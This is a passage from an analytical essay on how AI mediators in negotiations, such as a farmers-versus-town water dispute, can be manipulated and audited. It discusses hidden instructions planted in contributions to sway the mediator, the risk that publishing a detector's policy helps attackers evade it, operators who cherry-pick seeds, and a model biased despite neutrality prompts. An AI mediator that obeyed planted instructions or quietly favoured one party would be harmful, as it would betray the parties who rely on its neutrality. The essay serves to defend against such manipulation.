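These experiments don't show how well a biased mediator would work. The AI was instructed to persuade one person at a time and didn't claim to represent both sides. Its audience was survey participants with little to lose. A town negotiating over its water has advisers and a strong reason to check what the mediator tells it. On the other hand, people may be less guarded with a mediator they believe is neutral. Nobody in these experiments negotiated an agreement, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

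### Deliberate capture and unintended bias

Deliberate capture occurs when someone who controls the system, such as the operator or the company that supplies the model, uses that control to favour themselves or one of the parties. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could give one side an advantage in contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Unintended bias can come from a predictor trained on data from too few older people, or from a model's tendency to repeat unusual proposals.

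The town may lose the same amount whether the bias is deliberate or unintended, but different remedies work. Publishing the prompt would reveal an instruction to favour the farmers, but it would not have revealed the shift in the charity study, where the prompts already called for neutrality. An unintended bias becomes deliberate if the operator discovers it and keeps it because the results are convenient.

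#### Published prompts and rules

The operator can publish the question, the model version, the prompts, the aggregation rule and the stopping rule before anyone submits a preference. This prevents the operator from choosing, after seeing the preferences, the rule that selects its favourite draft. The parties also need evidence that the system used what the operator published, so someone they trust should be able to compare the published details with the system's records.

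Publishing both the mediator's prompt and the detector's policy would help anyone trying to get a hidden instruction past the detector. The operator could publish the prompt but show the policy only to an auditor whom both sides accept.

#### Joint choice of the mediator

The farmers and the town could each have a veto over the operator, the model and the wording of the question. The town could then reject a question that mentions only the fund. The vetoes work less well if only one side has the expertise to test the alternatives. The farmers' association might try five models and insist on the one that gives it the best terms, while the town cannot tell how they differ. A shared budget for independent advice would reduce that advantage.

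#### Several models from different suppliers

Models from several companies could each draft terms, so that no single supplier controlled all the drafts. The parties could then choose among them under a rule they had already agreed on. This arrangement protects the parties best against a supplier that biases its own model.

It offers less protection against a bias that the models share. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how their six models changed people's opinions, even though participants rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. If three models recommend the same deal, the town shouldn't treat that as three independent recommendations. Reruns and influence tests, which the next section covers, can help find a shared bias.

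#### Independent operation

An organisation with no stake in the water could run the system. Tessler and colleagues ask who should be responsible for training and deploying AI mediators, but leave the question open. A regional authority that wanted the farmers to win would be a poor choice, and so would a company that sold the farmers their irrigation software.

The way an operator is paid can give it a stake in the outcome even if it has no interest in the water itself. An operator that earns a fee only when the parties sign has a reason to push for any deal they will accept, including 80/30. If the farmers' association hires a mediator every year and each town hires one only once, the operator also has a reason to please the farmers. A fixed fee, paid in equal parts by both sides whether or not they agree, would remove the incentive to push for a deal. A body that neither side controls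 could assign operators to cases, which would weaken the incentive to please the farmers.

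## Checking an agreement before it binds

Filters for hidden instructions, identity checks and published prompts each address one way of manipulating an agreement. Because every filter misses some attacks, even the detector that Gudiño and colleagues used, it also helps to test the draft before the vote. The parties can do this without knowing who might have interfered or how.

The order of the checks matters too. Tracing comes first because it shows where to look. Corrections to the parties' predicted preferences come next, before testing, because they can change the draft.

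### Tracing each clause to its sources

*Beyond One User and One Model* (2026) proposes that when a team uses AI to interpret what people have told them, every theme or summary the model writes should link to the quotes that support it. Everyone on the team could then inspect the same evidence. In the water negotiation, a clause giving the farmers two thirds of the water would link to the sentence about the orchards. A clause with no source might come from the operator or the model, but it could also be a good compromise that no party had thought of.

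A link from a clause to a source doesn't prove that the source supports the clause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists five conditions that current systems often confuse: whether a citation is present, whether its source is relevant, whether the source supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the system has left out other evidence. If the farmer asked for two thirds of the water only in dry years, a clause granting that share every year could cite the request, which is relevant but doesn't support the clause.

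Similarity scores can miss even larger errors. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) point out that a summary can turn a speaker's opposition into support and still score highly, because it covers the same subject in similar words. They tested five language models on European Parliament debates by comparing what each summary attributed to a speaker with what that speaker had said. The summaries tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully.

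To find what an agreement omits, someone has to start from a participant's contribution and look for its effect on the text. Zaghouani's proposed system would let participants ask why a clause appears or what their own contribution influenced, and each answer would include a confidence score.

People may not use this information much. In the *PaperTrail* (2026) experiment, 26 researchers used a tool that compared individual claims in AI-written answers with evidence from the source papers. They trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface discouraged them from checking. A mediation would therefore need someone whose job is to follow the links.

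Tracing clauses back to the parties' statements doesn't detect misreporting, because a clause can match a false statement. It also threatens confidentiality. If the town could trace a clause to the farmers' private interview, it would learn what they were willing to give up. The operator could show each party only the links to its own contributions and let an auditor see all the links.

### Correcting predicted preferences

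The Habermas Machine has to predict participants' preferences, unlike Hale and Gratch's mediator, whose participants entered their own points. So far, Tessler and colleagues have only proposed letting participants see and correct the Habermas Machine's predictions.

In the earlier example, five representatives prefer A but write in a dialect, and prediction errors put B ahead by 5.1 votes to 3.9 on average. Corrections could reverse this result. If two of the five check and correct the predictions about them, the average becomes 4.5 votes each, and A leads only if a third does the same. That may be a lot to expect, since few Habermolt users ever corrected their delegates.

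A party can also replace an accurate prediction with a false one. If the mediator correctly infers that the farmers value water at 60 and the fund at 40, the farmers could "correct" this to 45 and 55 and gain the 3.6 points that the same lie earned them before. The risk is greater if they can watch the proposed deal change as they adjust the numbers. To limit this, the operator could collect all corrections before showing anyone a draft, using sample statements instead of the real ones. This would take each participant a few extra minutes, and only that participant would have to see the predictions about them.

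### Rerunning the mediation

#### With the names swapped

An auditor can test whether the mediator favours one side by swapping the parties' names and rerunning the mediation with everything else unchanged. Suppose the mediator has proposed the deal that gives the farmers all the water and half the fund, which is worth 80 points to them and 30 to the town. In the rerun, the party labelled "town" values the water at 60 and the fund at 40, while the party labelled "farmers" values the water at 40 and the fund at 60.

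If the mediator now gives the "farmers" the whole fund and half the water, they again get 80 points and the other side gets 30. The side called "farmers" has come out ahead with both sets of weights, so the mediator is biased towards farmers. If the "town" gets the 80 points instead, the advantage depends on the weights rather than the name, and the auditor should look for another cause, such as a prompt that favours whoever needs the water most.

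The name-swapping test is harder to run on prose. A statement about dying orchards obviously comes from a farmer, whatever name is attached to it. The auditor could remove such details, but might remove real preferences with them. Swapping names also can't reveal a bias against a dialect unless the auditor rewrites the statements in another dialect.

The effect of the order of contributions is worth testing in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues found that a speech's position in the debate affected its chance of inclusion, while *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order on summaries of survey opinions. An operator can't assume either result applies to its own system.

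#### With other seeds and models

A seed is a number that determines a model's random choices, so a new seed can produce a different draft from the same contributions. By rerunning the procedure with new seeds, an auditor can catch an operator who kept generating texts until a favourable one won. If such a text wins only one run in four, as in the earlier example, it has only about a 2% chance of winning a majority of ten reruns. The published result would look unusual, and the operator would have to explain it.

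Comparing a model's output with that of other models can reveal a slant peculiar to that model, but not one they all share. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared summaries by 18 models, whose overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. For each of two questions, the researchers also asked 1,000 people whether their opinion differed from most people's. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the rest, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs.

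Reruns use the same contributions, so false preferences and fake participants affect every rerun. Rerunning takes little time, but sending the contributions to more companies gives more people a chance to leak them.

### Removing one contribution at a time

An auditor can measure a participant's influence by removing that person's contribution and repeating the procedure. In the manipulated vote among the nine representatives, B's four supporters reported the ranking B, C, A instead of their honest B, A, C, and B won. The table shows the result under the Schulze method when one representative is removed.

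| Ballot removed | A against B | B against C | C against A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–4 | 7–2 | 6–3 | B |
| One of the three A, B, C | 4–4 | 6–2 | 6–2 | B |
| One of the four B, C, A | 5–3 | 6–2 | 5–3 | A and B tie |
| One of the two C, A, B | 4–4 | 7–1 | 5–3 | B |

Removing any one of B's supporters weakens B's path to A through C from 6 to 5. A's direct win over B also has a strength of 5, so A and B tie. Removing anyone else turns A's narrow win over B into a draw, and B stays ahead.

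The result doesn't prove that the four misreported their preferences, because four people who sincerely preferred B, then C, then A would have submitted the same ballots and produced the same table. The test detects only influence on the outcome, so in a close vote it can also flag people who told the truth. For example, A wins on the honest ballots, but removing any one of the five representatives who prefer A to B causes a tie.

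#### Possible manipulators

*Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2014) uses a more selective test. A group of voters are possible manipulators if they might sincerely hold other rankings that would have elected a different option, and if under those rankings they all prefer the actual winner to that option. B's four supporters meet this definition. If their true ranking were B, A, C, honest ballots would have elected A, which they like less than B. None of the three blocs meets the definition on the honest ballots.

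Even this test identifies only *possible* manipulators, because nobody else knows a voter's real preferences, so any voter can claim to have voted honestly. Dey and colleagues say that identifying the same voters repeatedly across many elections could be suggestive evidence of manipulation. A water district that votes every year could keep a record of these results, though a group with consistently unusual preferences might also look suspicious even if it votes honestly.

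How hard the calculation is depends on the voting rule. Dey and colleagues prove that it is fast for the Borda count but NP-complete for the single transferable vote, which eliminates options one at a time. They did not study the Schulze method, but four suspects ranking three drafts can produce only 1,296 combinations of rankings to check.

#### Removal tests on text

When the contributions are prose, the auditor has to generate a new draft each time they remove one. Because drafts vary somewhat even when the contributions stay the same, the auditor should repeat each removal several times and compare the changes with those between reruns with nothing removed. A contribution containing a hidden instruction may have an unusually large effect on the draft, but so may an original proposal that everyone likes.

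Removing a single contribution also doesn't reveal copies. If someone has submitted 200 versions of one complaint, removing one will leave the draft much the same because the other 199 remain. The auditor would have to remove the whole group of similar comments. In a negotiation between two parties, removing one side leaves nothing to mediate, but the auditor could remove one sentence or requirement at a time.

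Zaghouani estimates how much time and computing power large deliberations would take. The system would test only contributions that seemed likely to have influenced a clause.

| Participants | Tracing | Removal tests | Human review | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $8 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | $80 |
| 50,000 | 12 hours | 18 hours | More than 24 hours | $800 |

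These are estimates for a system that Zaghouani has not yet built, so it has no measured detection rates. Even if the estimates are too low, computing costs would matter less than the time people spend on review.

### Checking large groups in layers

A statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is difficult for a person to check. Tessler and colleagues note that it may even be hard to tell whether the model invented some of the opinions in its summary. They propose aggregating opinions hierarchically, with 100 tables of ten residents grouped into ten clusters of ten tables, which would divide the work into parts that people can inspect.

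Each drafting step would have only ten inputs, which makes it easier to find where a view disappeared. The 100 tables could work at the same time, but the full process would need three rounds of drafting and review. Smaller tables make it easier to identify who said what, so the operator might publish the table statements but not the individual opinions.

The parliamentary study offers some evidence for summarising in stages. Asking a model to give all speakers equal attention did not correct its neglect of the middle speeches. Cunningham and colleagues then had the models summarise each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and combine the results. This substantially reduced the effect of speaking order, but differences between political parties and between languages remained.

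#### Containing a local attack

A hidden instruction at one table would at first reach only the model drafting that table's statement. The ten residents could reject the text before it went further. If they missed the problem, the instruction might remain in the statement and affect the cluster, so the operator should treat table statements with the same suspicion as individual contributions.

Layers give less protection against a coalition that can choose where its members sit. If a simple majority decides at every level, six people can control a table of ten, six tables can control a cluster, and six clusters can control the result. A coalition of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people could therefore win against the other 784. Assigning seats at random would make such an arrangement extremely unlikely.

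#### Losing a scattered minority

Random seating can also keep a minority's views out of the final text. If 200 of the 1,000 residents want guaranteed water for the downstream village, each table will have about two of them. When tables follow their majorities, fewer than one table in 100 will have the six supporters needed to carry the proposal. If the same 200 people sat together, they would control 20 tables, and the final text would probably mention their proposal.

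In mathematical models of voting in layers, repeated majority votes can eliminate a view that many people hold. In *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations*, random groups of three elect representatives by majority, and those representatives form new groups and do the same. A view held by 45% of people disappears within eight levels. The rule for ties can eliminate even a majority view. In *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (2013), a tie in an even-sized group favours the party in power, and a challenger with 70% support has none left after six levels.

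Three levels of voting can be enough to defeat a change that most people want. If each seat at tables of ten has a 55% chance of going to someone who wants to change the water shares, and ties preserve the current shares, about 50% of tables would support the change. About 39% of clusters would then support it, and it would have only about a 15% chance of winning the final round. Tables of eleven would avoid ties.

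An AI mediator does not have to follow a majority so strictly. The Habermas Machine's first statements gave the minority a weight close to its share of the group, so a minority concern might stay in the text. But it would have to last through three rounds of drafting, and Tessler and colleagues have not tested the hierarchical version.

The operator could look for minorities whose views were lost by comparing opinions across tables. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranks online comments using a condition called justified representation, which says that every sufficiently large group that approves of the same comment should get a place among the top comments. If the final text had room for ten points, 100 residents who supported the same proposal could claim one, wherever they sat. The 200 who want water for the village would easily qualify, but to discover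 that they agreed, the operator would need to let people vote on proposals from other tables.

Software that searches for unusual opinions would not be a good substitute for asking people whether they consider themselves a minority. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the people whose opinions the software flagged as unusual overlapped by less than 10% with those who considered themselves a minority.

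### Human review of the draft

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the Habermas Machine's draft before the participants see it. A reviewer who knows the dispute could notice that a clause is too vague to carry out, that the model has dropped the farmers' condition about dry years, or that the text repeats an instruction from one contribution.

The reviewer would probably miss a false preference because it looks the same as a true one. A small but consistent bias, like the one in the charity study, is also hard to see in a single case.

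AI can help people review an agreement, but letting it replace them is riskier. Tessler and colleagues cite an experiment in which critiques written by a model helped people find more flaws in summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that when general-purpose models rated summaries themselves, their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

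Human review takes longer than any of the automated checks, and the reviewer needs access to private contributions to do it properly. Editing also gives the reviewer some of the drafter's influence, so both parties should approve the reviewer beforehand and be able to see the edits.

### Tamper-evident records

A published prompt is useful only if the operator used it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", an append-only record that would link people's input to the changes it led to. The idea draws on software security, where developers use public logs and cryptographic proofs to show that nobody has secretly altered a program.

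The operator of a mediation could record every prompt, model version, seed, contribution and draft. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry, called a digital fingerprint. If the operator later changed a prompt, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An auditor with a copy of the latest fingerprint could detect the change even if the operator had recalculated all the others.

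An operator could test a hundred seeds in private and record only the run it liked, leaving no trace of the others. The parties could prevent this by each submitting a number in a sealed message and having the operator use the sum as the seed. This works only if the model always produces the same text from the same seed and inputs, which some commercial services do not guarantee.

The record also would not show that an honestly published prompt is biased or that a party has lied. Keeping the record takes almost no time, but auditing it takes longer, and it permanently stores sensitive information. Publishing only the fingerprints does not fully protect that information. If the farmers divide 100 points between two issues in whole numbers, there are only 101 possible divisions, so the town could calculate the fingerprint of each and find the match. Attaching a long secret number to each entry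 before calculating its fingerprint would prevent that.

### Ratification by secret vote

A final vote lets people reject a bad agreement whatever made it bad. If the ballot is secret, a landowner who has bought or threatened voters can't check whether they obeyed. But residents also can't check how their own representative voted. And when there are only two parties, a secret ballot can't hide what each decided. If the farmers accept and the deal fails, they know the town refused. Each side can still hold a secret vote among its own members and announce only the result.

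The options on the ballot affect whether the vote can correct a manipulated result. If the nine representatives choose between B and no agreement, B may pass because those who prefer A would still rather have B than nothing. If they choose between A and B, A wins 5 to 4. With only two options, B's supporters gain nothing by lying, so the vote reverses the effect of their earlier false rankings.

However, the same vote would also overturn B if the four supporters had been sincere, even though six of the nine representatives would then prefer C to A. Whoever chooses the alternative to B also has considerable power, because B would beat C by 7 to 2. The parties should agree on how to choose the alternative before anyone submits a ranking.

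Ratification protects people only from problems that they notice and that would make them reject the agreement. Fake participants can also vote unless identity checks exclude them. The town might still approve the deal worth 30 points, or the one worth 54.5 that the farmers' lie produced.

The earlier checks can make the vote more informed. If a rerun produced the 60/60 deal, the auditor could show it to the town before the vote. The farmers would lose some confidentiality, because the town could use the two deals to infer how much they value the water.
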